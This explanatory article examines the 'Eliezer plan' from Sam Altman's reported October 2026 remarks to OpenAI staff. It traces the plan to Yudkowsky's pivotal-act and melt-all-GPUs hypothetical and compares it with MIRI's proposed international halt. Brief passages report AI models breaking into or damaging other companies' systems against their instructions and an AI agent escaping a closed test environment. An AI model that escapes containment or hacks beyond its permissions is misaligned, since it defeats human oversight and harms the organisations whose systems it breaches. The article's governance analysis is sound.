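# The "Eliezer plan" in Sam Altman's October 2026 remarks to OpenAI staff

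## What did Altman tell OpenAI staff in October 2026?

In October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described to employees three ways the race to build advanced AI might end. In the third, which he called the "Eliezer plan" and "terrible", one company builds self-improving AI first and uses the resulting economic power to leave every rival without the chips that AI requires.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Its main competitors are Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them depend on GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running large AI models, though people often use the term loosely for any AI chip. Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI, and it depends mostly on how many advanced chips a developer controls. In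 a July 2026 interview, summarised for Chinese readers in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman named chips and electricity as OpenAI's main physical bottlenecks and admitted that he had badly underestimated how much compute AI would need.

The scenario also depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. If this worked, a lab's progress would depend less on how many human researchers it could hire, and the first lab to manage it might gain a growing lead over the others. Many people in the field expect RSI to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI is working towards something close to the first step. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* covers a note in which Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, listed an automated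 AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals.

### The meeting and the report of it

Everything the public knows about the talk goes back to one article, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which appeared on 19 October 2026 and dated the talk to the week before. According to 虎嗅's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the reporters were Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, and they relied on two people who knew what Altman had said. Their article opens by saying that Altman told staff about "three proposals the industry has discussed" for developing AI safely. He was surveying other people's ideas along with his own, and OpenAI has not adopted the list as a strategy.

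Other outlets soon retold the story. The fullest version is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan, places the talk at an all-staff meeting. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), from Pakistan's The News International, gives Altman's remarks in English. These versions agree on the three paths and on Altman's opinion of the third, but this is weak confirmation because they all repeat the same two people. They also contain errors. For example, 龙 calls Demis Hassabis the former head of DeepMind, which Hassabis still runs.

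The talk followed a run of safety incidents. 龙 reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into or damaged the systems of their own developers or other companies, and that some had done so even though they "knew" they should not. OpenAI was hurrying to build safeguards before its next major release. Some employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers. Altman complained that the industry had produced too few workable "speed limits" for AI. 新智元 reported that he said this at the meeting, while 虎嗅 reported that he had said it to staff earlier. In both accounts, the three endgames were possible ways to fill that gap.

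### Inspectors or a joint laboratory

The first endgame is an international organisation that enforces safety standards for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Both of The Information's sources said that Altman seemed to prefer this path, according to 新智元. He had proposed such an agency in May 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*, published with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. According to 虎嗅's summary, *Governance of superintelligence* called for an agency that could inspect advanced systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict those above a certain level of capability or compute. The agency could track compute and energy use to find out who was working at the frontier. Some accounts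 of the October talk describe similar measures. The News International mentions audits before release and independent checks at all frontier labs, and the Colombian magazine Semana's *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, describió los 3 posibles finales* (2026) adds controls on the resources that developers use. Those details may come from the 2023 essay, since 龙 attributes to the talk only an organisation that enforces standards. 虎嗅 pointed out that the talk did not make clear whether the agency could enter a lab or halt a release.

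The second endgame, the "Demis plan", is a joint laboratory. Hassabis proposed about ten years ago that countries develop advanced AI together in an institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In Altman's version, the main AI companies would in effect merge, or channel their work through a single body, which would supply new models to the participating countries. Hassabis's recent proposal is much milder. In July 2026, 虎嗅 reported, he called for a standards body resembling FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

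新智元 pointed out that a merged lab with no competitors could slow down without fear of being overtaken. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly promises that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. But the one known attempt to combine two of the leading labs failed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered his job to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and raised the possibility of merging the companies. Amodei turned down both. Even a successful merger would leave the strongest AI in the hands of one institution, as would the third path. 新智元 saw the difference as being that a merger creates that institution by signed agreement, while the third path creates it by defeating everyone else.

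### The "Eliezer plan"

On the third path, the first developer to achieve RSI uses the resulting economic power to deprive all other developers of compute, without needing anyone's consent. Altman described the last step as "melt everyone else's GPUs". The name "Eliezer plan" refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could end human life. In a 2022 essay, he used burning all GPUs as an illustration but said he did not recommend it.

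The accounts include almost nothing about how one step would lead to the next. A lab with self-improving AI might bring in money by selling the work of its systems, running its own businesses, or attracting investors who expect it to win, but none of the retellings attributes any of these ideas to Altman. They also don't cover how large the lead would have to be, how long the lab would need to hold it, or what would stop a supplier or a government from intervening. As far as anyone outside the meeting can tell, Altman sketched an outcome and a rough order of events.

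Altman told staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," and explained that he had included the "Eliezer plan" for completeness. He reportedly objected that it would put advanced AI under the control of one company. Altman has also opposed a single superintelligence in public, as the title of Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) indicates. At least one source said that people inside OpenAI heard the plan's name as a dig at Anthropic.

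Not all the phrases now attached to the "Eliezer plan" are Altman's. The table sorts the ones that matter most.

| Wording or claim | Status | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "melt everyone else's GPUs" | Quotation | The News International; with "melts" in the headline of The Information |
| "Obviously I think that one's terrible" | Quotation | The News International; in Chinese translation in 龙 and 新智元 |
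| RSI brings economic power, which the lab uses to take away rivals' compute | Paraphrase | 龙, 新智元 |
| Altman included the path for completeness | Paraphrase | 龙, 新智元 |
| OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote | Paraphrase | 龙, 虎嗅 |
| OpenAI cannot afford to lose ground | Paraphrase in English; partly in quotation marks in Chinese | The News International, 龙 |
| The economic power is "overwhelming", and the lab uses it to "starve rivals" | The outlet's own wording | The News International |
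| Money does the work that nanomachines do in Yudkowsky's version | Later commentary | 新智元 |

Even the two quotations may not show exactly what Altman meant. They come from people describing the meeting, whose accounts leave out the surrounding sentences. Second-hand accounts also often lose the speaker's tone, so it is hard to tell whether Altman said "melt" in passing, perhaps as a joke, or to explain a mechanism.

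### A choice within a year

Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within the next year which of the paths to promote. He said that both the inspection agency and the joint laboratory would need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors in the meantime. 虎嗅 considered it the central contradiction of the talk that the company has to keep racing for superintelligence now in order to build it safely later. Commercial pressure also pushes the company to keep racing, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

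The remark fits poorly with what Altman had said elsewhere. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published in mid-September, he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* describes another address to employees, in which he said that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other labs, which could raise antitrust problems. Most of this is consistent if Altman is willing to slow down with competitors but not alone. However, OpenAI did pause alone in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company has since said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

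Six weeks after the talk, Altman seemed to be leaning further towards the first path. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Part of their argument for regulation was that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, the same worry about losing ground that came up in October.

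The proposal lacks the inspections that make the IAEA a useful model. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that labs kept to the limits, what would happen to a lab that broke them, or where the first limit should lie. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning an American industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start around the turn of the year. It would support independent evaluators working inside the labs, but it would not be an international agency with powers of inspection. The companies reportedly still disagree on whether it should test models itself or leave the testing to others.

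### Buying chips or destroying them

The accounts differ on what the winning lab would physically do. In 龙's version, the lab uses its economic strength to deprive other developers of compute, which suggests buying up chips or the capacity to make them. 虎嗅 describes a company strong enough to keep competitors from obtaining the compute they need, which would limit their future supply. 新智元 opens with a company that uses the money it has earned to melt everyone's GPUs, but later has the company cutting off the others' compute. In The News International, the lab both melts the GPUs and starves its rivals of hardware. Semana introduces the scenario as one company gathering enough power to leave all its rivals behind.

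The term "compute denial" covers any way of keeping rivals from obtaining or using AI chips, whether by purchase, contract, law or destruction. These methods have very different effects. If a rich lab bought every advanced chip produced from a given day onwards, a rival could still serve customers and train models on the chips it already owned, and would fall behind gradually as the buyer's stock grew. If the lab instead disabled the rival's chips, the rival would lose its products and research immediately.

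The two methods also require different abilities. A buyer needs money and willing sellers, and purchases on that scale would be hard to hide from suppliers, competitors and competition authorities. A saboteur needs access to buildings and networks that other companies guard, possibly in several countries. Sabotage would be a serious crime, or something closer to an act of war if a government owned the chips. There are also cases in between. A rich enough lab could buy its rivals' data centres, or the rivals themselves, and so take away their existing chips without damaging them.

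The little evidence there is suggests that Altman meant buying the rivals' compute rather than destroying it. Both 龙 and 新智元 say that self-improving AI would first bring economic power, and that the rivals would then lose their compute. The economic step would be odd to include if the lab meant to wreck the hardware, because sabotage would depend more on technical superiority from RSI, in hacking for instance, than on wealth. On this reading, "melt" is a figure of speech that Altman borrowed from Yudkowsky along with his name. The literal reading is supported by the verb itself and by the same borrowing, since the GPUs in Yudkowsky's illustration really do burn. Altman may also have had no particular method in mind.

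Altman's stated objection does not help decide between the two readings, since one company would end up controlling advanced AI either way. It is unclear from the reports whether "economic power" was his own phrase or a summary by one of the two sources, which matters because the argument for the purchase reading relies on those words. It is also unclear whether "everyone else" meant the handful of other frontier labs or every developer in the world, including governments.

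## Where does the idea of melting all GPUs come from?

The idea of melting all GPUs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was using it by 2021 as an example of what a careful lab might have to do with its first very powerful AI. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit he co-founded in 2000. He also started LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. He works on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. He thinks nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, and that one failure with such a system would kill everyone.

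These opinions reached a wide public in 2025, when Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the book as an instant bestseller, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. By the time Altman spoke of an "Eliezer plan", most people at an AI company would have known who Eliezer was.

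### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls an action on the scale of melting every GPU a "pivotal act". His entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online reference site, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes an equally lasting difference for the worse. When discussing AI, Yudkowsky usually uses the term more narrowly, for a single action taken with powerful AI that lastingly prevents anyone from building an AI that destroys the world.

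The entry explains the threshold with a deck of mostly ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a disaster, and the dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears. Most advances in AI are ordinary cards. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable without being pivotal, because the game would go on much as before.

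| Event | How Arbital classes it |
|---|---|
| Preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, with acceptable collateral damage | Potential pivotal act |
| Copying human minds into computers and running them at speeds closer to an AI's | Potential pivotal act |
| Making some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive | Potential pivotal act |
| A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline |
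| Curing cancer | Not pivotal |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Not pivotal |
| Making a billion dollars on the stock market | Not pivotal |

One event on the list has happened since. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), more proofs quickly followed, and Google joined in. The Riemann proof was a splendid achievement, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test because it did nothing to settle whether future AI will be safe.

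Yudkowsky set the bar so high because he expected people to stretch the term. Suppose a donor who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher might apply with a paper on a manageable subject, such as self-driving lorries and unemployment, and argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each of these effects might be real, but the paper would be one small influence among many, and Yudkowsky wanted a word that excluded it.

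His contrasting case is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster. The copies would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But each would have about 27 years of working time for every day that passed outside, so they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. This case counts because it would change what everyone else ought to do next.

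### Why succeeding first would not be enough

Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act is needed because the first careful group to build powerful AI could not simply use it well. He explains why in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. AGI means AI with at least human ability across most kinds of thinking.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that several groups will be able to build dangerous AI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods for using them. He supposed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. Weaker and weaker groups would follow, each needing a smaller share of the world's computing power than the last.

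One careless group would then be enough for catastrophe, however careful the others were. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky believes that alignment has a "first critical try", because the first serious mistake with a system capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to correct it. An agreement among the leading labs to hold back would allow more time, but he thinks the deadline would remain unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He has since campaigned for a treaty to bring about that kind of halt.

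A careful group also could not solve the problem by building an AI too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He chose Facebook's laboratory as the careless competitor because, he wrote, its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. Succeeding first therefore gives a careful group only a head start. To turn that into lasting safety, the group must use its AI to stop all the others while it still has few or no competitors.

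The last step of Yudkowsky's argument rules out modest ways of stopping every other developer, and he concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts." If some harmless action could stop them all, he argued, people could take it today without waiting for AI. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The careful group would therefore need an AI that can do things its builders could not work out how to do, and an AI that capable is dangerous in itself.

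The argument depends mostly on the claim about the careless group. If alignment methods required few resources and were easy to copy, the leader could publish them, and the latecomers' systems might be safe too. The claim also assumes that the leader's AI could not protect people from a weaker rival's AI once that AI was running. Such a defence would be impossible in Yudkowsky's usual picture of an attack, in which microscopic machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. Someone who expects slower and more visible attacks has less reason to think that anyone must disable the competition in advance. Separately, the AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that a lab planning to stop its rivals by force would make the race more dangerous.

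### From "melt" to "burn"

Yudkowsky had made much of this argument on 5 September 2021 in a Discord conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024. MIRI published the transcript almost unedited. The two discussed what would happen once a few developers had AGI. Yudkowsky said that even if many social difficulties had been resolved by then, there would be only three months to two years before too many others had it too, and that somebody would have to "flip the gameboard" within that time.

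He added that every act strong enough to do so lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously consider. To avoid arguing about any act he actually favoured, he usually gave a different one as his example: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." Nanosystems are machines built on the scale of molecules. These would copy themselves, spread over the Earth and find the chips wherever they were. Much of the difficulty would be in melting only the GPUs, because the machines would have to move among people, animals and other equipment without harming them.

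Ngo proposed a gentler pivotal act, in which AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than building nanosystems. An AI that did alignment research would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and he wanted to keep a powerful system away from both. Ngo called this a crux of their disagreement. He thought it plausible that an AI could understand the world far better than people do and still have little of the machinery needed to pursue goals in it.

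Yudkowsky and Ngo used theorem proving as a test case. Yudkowsky agreed that a superhuman theorem-prover might be comparatively safe to build, and said he would switch to that line of research at once if a proof could save the world, but he could not think of one that would. Ngo also suggested a scientific AI that could not work coherently for more than a few days. Yudkowsky again replied that weakening the AI might well make it safer, but someone still had to say what the weakened AI would do to stop everyone else.

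The published conversations spread Yudkowsky's vocabulary. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* reports that use of the term "pivotal act" grew rapidly after the conversations came out, mostly among people who picked it up from context and never read the definition. Its author had begun to hear the term only in 2020. The GPU example appeared again in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, with "burn" in place of "melt".

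### What the example was for

Yudkowsky used the GPU example to indicate roughly how much power an AI would need to stop every other developer, and he described burning all GPUs as "a mild overestimate" of that power. The word "overestimate" matters because, if nothing easier would work, burning all GPUs would itself be the least demanding pivotal act, and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it.

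Anyone who knows roughly how powerful the AI must be also knows which alignment problem has to be solved. Yudkowsky wrote that many proposals for safe AI fail when someone asks how they would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Some proposals yield a system too weak to do this. Others allow a system that is strong enough but no longer easy to align. On this view, a lab that has made a well-behaved chatbot has learned little about whether it could control an AI powerful enough to end the race.

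The example also shows why it would be hard to train an AI for such a task. Developers train AI by letting it attempt a task many times and correcting it. They couldn't do this with burning the world's GPUs because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, people would notice the failed attempts. They would have to train the system on safer, cheaper tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous one it had never attempted. He considered this one of the main reasons alignment is so difficult.

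### The disclaimers

In both texts, Yudkowsky explicitly denied that he planned to melt GPUs. In 2021 he said that it was not the easiest pivotal act to align and that "we should do some other thing instead". In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that nobody would actually want to use a powerful AGI for this, since sending nanomachines to find chips in such a complicated environment would be needlessly difficult. He said the example suited him because he could truthfully tell anyone outraged by it that he had no plan to do it.

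Yudkowsky never recommended melting GPUs, and in these denials he rejected the method mostly on engineering grounds. But he still maintained that survival required someone to do something about as powerful. He told Ngo that he had a particular alternative in mind, which would be easier to align but just as unacceptable politically, and he did not describe it.

Yudkowsky was much less sure that anybody could get into a position to do it. A reader once asked whether the team would have a major government's support, suggesting that without it the nearest authorities would arrest the team and seize its AI. Yudkowsky replied that he could not see a realistic way to reach that position in anything like the present world, even if the alignment problem were solved. He did not expect the owners of the big labs, or the governments where the labs are based, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal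 act. The least implausible routes he could offer were for Demis Hassabis, after whom Altman named the joint-laboratory endgame, to form a secret team inside DeepMind or make an emergency pact with Singapore.

The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to take the AI from a small state that had just helped destroy a great deal of other people's property. Yudkowsky replied in part that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. That might protect the team, but it turns a safety measure into a military threat against anyone who objects.

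In practice, Yudkowsky recommended far more modest measures. According to MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations, he wanted more capacity to run large alignment experiments in private, more secrecy in general, and a search for exceptional researchers with new ideas. He did not think any one route to survival was likely enough to concentrate on.

In a note added to the transcript two months later, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything in it as his main idea or main scenario. Calling an endgame the "Eliezer plan" is the sort of shorthand he was trying to prevent. He suggested wording such as "In a conversation in September of 2021, Eliezer sketched a hypothetical" instead.

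### How the phrase could have reached Altman

Altman and Yudkowsky have been arguing in public since at least December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That month Altman wrote on Twitter that there would be "scary moments" on the way to AGI but that the benefits made the challenges worth overcoming. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, describes a post in which Yudkowsky in effect blamed Altman and others in the industry for the coming end of the human race.

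On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to find funding when few took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". For this, Altman added, Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The compliment was barbed, because OpenAI's founding had distressed Yudkowsky. Later that month Yudkowsky said on a podcast that after the founding he had cried alone late at night, thinking, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), which quotes this remark, suggests that Altman's praise could be read as trolling. The praise could also be sincere, if Altman thought that Yudkowsky's warnings had drawn talent and money into AI and that this was good.

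Altman also knew Yudkowsky's case. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in 2023 to make the strongest version of it, he conceded that there was some chance that there was no hope. According to the notes in *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, he also praised one of Yudkowsky's posts on why alignment is hard, which the note-taker believed was *AGI Ruin*. If so, Altman had probably read the GPU example by then, and the passage in which Yudkowsky disowns it.

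In the same interview Altman answered the argument about the first critical try. He said the only way he knew to fix the problem was to keep iterating and to eliminate the cases in which developers have one chance to get it right. His essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) similarly favours building AGI soon but having it improve slowly, in the hope that people can learn from experience how to make it safe and developers can agree to slow down at critical moments. The essay acknowledges that an AGI able to speed up its own progress, the kind of AI the "Eliezer plan" begins with, might cause major changes surprisingly quickly.

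None of the available accounts of the October 2026 talk gives Altman's own explanation of the name. According to 龙, the employees who heard it as a dig at Anthropic were thinking of Yudkowsky's connections with central figures there, but that is their interpretation. Altman may have wanted a label that his audience would recognise, or he may have been teasing an old opponent. The word "melt" is a small clue to where he got the image, because the 2021 dialogue uses it while *AGI Ruin* uses "burn". But after five years of repetition, Altman could have picked up either version from almost anyone in the field.

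## Is the "Eliezer plan" what Yudkowsky proposes?

Yudkowsky does not propose the "Eliezer plan". He came up with the image of melting GPUs, and he argued that the first careful group to build very powerful AI would have to stop all the others. But he offered the GPU version as a hypothetical, and since 2023 he has campaigned for governments to stop every company from building superintelligence, including whichever one is ahead. Altman's scenario also differs from Yudkowsky's hypothetical.

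| | The "Eliezer plan", according to press accounts | Yudkowsky's GPU example of a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The first developer to achieve RSI | A careful group with the first sufficiently powerful AI |
| Means | The economic power that RSI brings | Nanomachines that copy themselves |
| Purpose | Unclear, though it appears on a list of proposals for developing AI safely | To prevent anyone from building an AI that kills everyone |
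| Which GPUs go | Everyone else's | All of them |
| Must the AI be aligned first? | No account mentions it | Yes, at least well enough to do this one job safely |
| Do others have to consent? | No | No |
| What happens afterwards | One company controls advanced AI | Nobody can train a dangerous AI, and the rest is open |

### What Altman's version keeps and changes

Altman kept the outline of Yudkowsky's example, in which one developer builds very powerful AI before anyone else and uses it to stop all the others by targeting their chips.

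The most visible change is from nanomachines to money. Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act by its result, so a company that bought up the world's chips and kept them out of other hands for good would in principle have performed one. But he would probably doubt that money could do it, because a buyer needs willing sellers and he assumes that the other developers don't want to be stopped. An AI that could earn enough to outbid them and the governments behind them might also have to be about as capable as one that builds nanomachines, and about as dangerous to use. If so, using money instead would make the plan look more ordinary but wouldn't make it safer.

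A small change of wording matters more. The machines in Yudkowsky's example melt "all GPUs", while the company in Altman's scenario melts "everyone else's". Melting every GPU would halt AI development, because nobody, including the group that acted, could train a large model until someone rebuilt the chip industry. Melting only the rivals' GPUs would give the winner a monopoly and let it go on training larger models.

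The purposes may be more similar than they seem. A company without rivals, like a merged laboratory, could at least slow down, although Altman's objection makes the third path sound like a bid for dominance. In Yudkowsky's example, the group that acted would hold enormous power over everyone else, even though its aim is to prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky would probably find the missing alignment step the most serious difference. The accounts of Altman's scenario go straight from self-improving AI to wealth, as though the AI would obviously work for the company that built it. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to align such a system, the company would get rid of its competitors, and then its staff would die along with everyone else.

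In a 2025 blog post, MIRI considers a single AI project under tight international controls, in a world that bans all other frontier development, and concludes: "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." By the same reasoning, a private company that had just cut off its rivals would be unlikely to do better, because it would face fewer outside checks.

### What Yudkowsky has asked for since 2023

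When Yudkowsky wrote about melting GPUs, he expected little from governments or anyone else. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

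In a March 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs, and to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. He allowed no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. Countries would track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad.

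The passage on enforcement made the article notorious. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Critics called this nuclear blackmail and argued that no nuclear power would give in, because that would invite more threats. Defenders replied that he was describing a treaty like those on nuclear and biological weapons, and that he had not asked the United States to threaten anyone on its own.

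The defenders are right that the agreement comes first and force comes last. The critics still have a point about the danger, because the airstrike would hit a country that never accepted the rules. Yudkowsky's policy most resembles the "Eliezer plan" here, because a coalition of states would be destroying other people's GPUs without their consent. But those states would have given up large training runs themselves.

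He asks for the same thing in later statements. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out the following month, and its title rules out a good outcome even if a responsible developer builds superintelligence first.

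In 2026 MIRI was still asking for a worldwide halt. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions an opinion piece in The Hill in which the institute urged the US government to lead the coordination. The book's anniversary post in September shows how little Yudkowsky and colleagues trust OpenAI, which might win the race. They say that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, and they complain that OpenAI admitted only part of this at the end of July.

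### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, including Scher and Abecassis, sets out what a halt would involve. It starts from the book's warning and covers what governments should do about it. Yudkowsky is not an author and may disagree with details, but the draft follows the outline of his Time article.

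The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first executive council. Neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

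The central rule limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during training. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and the coalition would monitor the work. Above 10²⁴, new training would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using existing models, but OpenAI could not train its next large one.

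Governments could check this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips as manufacturers produced them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, so one small hidden cluster would be of little use to someone breaking the rules.

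Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of the checking, which would allow fewer inspections and more freedom to use the chips for harmless purposes.

Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and soon after that anyone could train it without permission. They would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, though they admit that restricting research is "normally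 a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

The coalition would start by restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed outside it. If that country worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues do not specify those means in their main text, but the phrase seems broad enough to include the airstrikes in the Time article.

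Scher and colleagues admit that under their proposal, people would go without the benefits of better AI and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak sensitive information, investors would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably reject the proposal.

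They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that technical progress could make the agreement obsolete. AI that can do much of the work of AI research, which is where the "Eliezer plan" starts, would be especially hard to contain. Its owners could use it on chips they already had to find more efficient training methods, so governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

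### How the halt differs from Altman's preferred endgame

The international agency Altman described in his 2023 essay would use many of the same methods, including inspections and compute tracking. 龙 points out that the agency would need the cooperation of every country that develops frontier models. MIRI's coalition would need it too. Yudkowsky's present position is therefore closer to the endgame Altman prefers than to the one Altman named after him.

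Under Altman's agency, a lab could train and release the next large model if it met the safety standards. Under MIRI's draft, no lab could train it, whatever evidence of safety it offered, until governments lifted the ban, perhaps decades later. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because they believe nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". They think an inspector, who can check whether nuclear material has gone missing, would have no comparable way to tell whether a superintelligence was safe.

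The difference could shrink with time. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. Such a project would be a form of supervised development. If Altman's agency refused to approve anything above a certain level until it had very strong evidence of safety, it would in effect be enforcing a halt. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 are a partial step towards this.

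The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong the evidence must be and how best to get it. People who favour supervised development worry that a halt lasting decades would break down, and hope AI systems somewhat more capable than today's could do much of the safety research under close control. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be riskier to build.

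### How fair is the label?

The label fairly credits Yudkowsky with the image. It also reflects his continuing belief that somebody must stop every developer, willing or not. In 2021 he imagined a small group doing this with a powerful AI, and now he wants governments to do it without one. His definition of a pivotal act leaves some room for this change, since Arbital classes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

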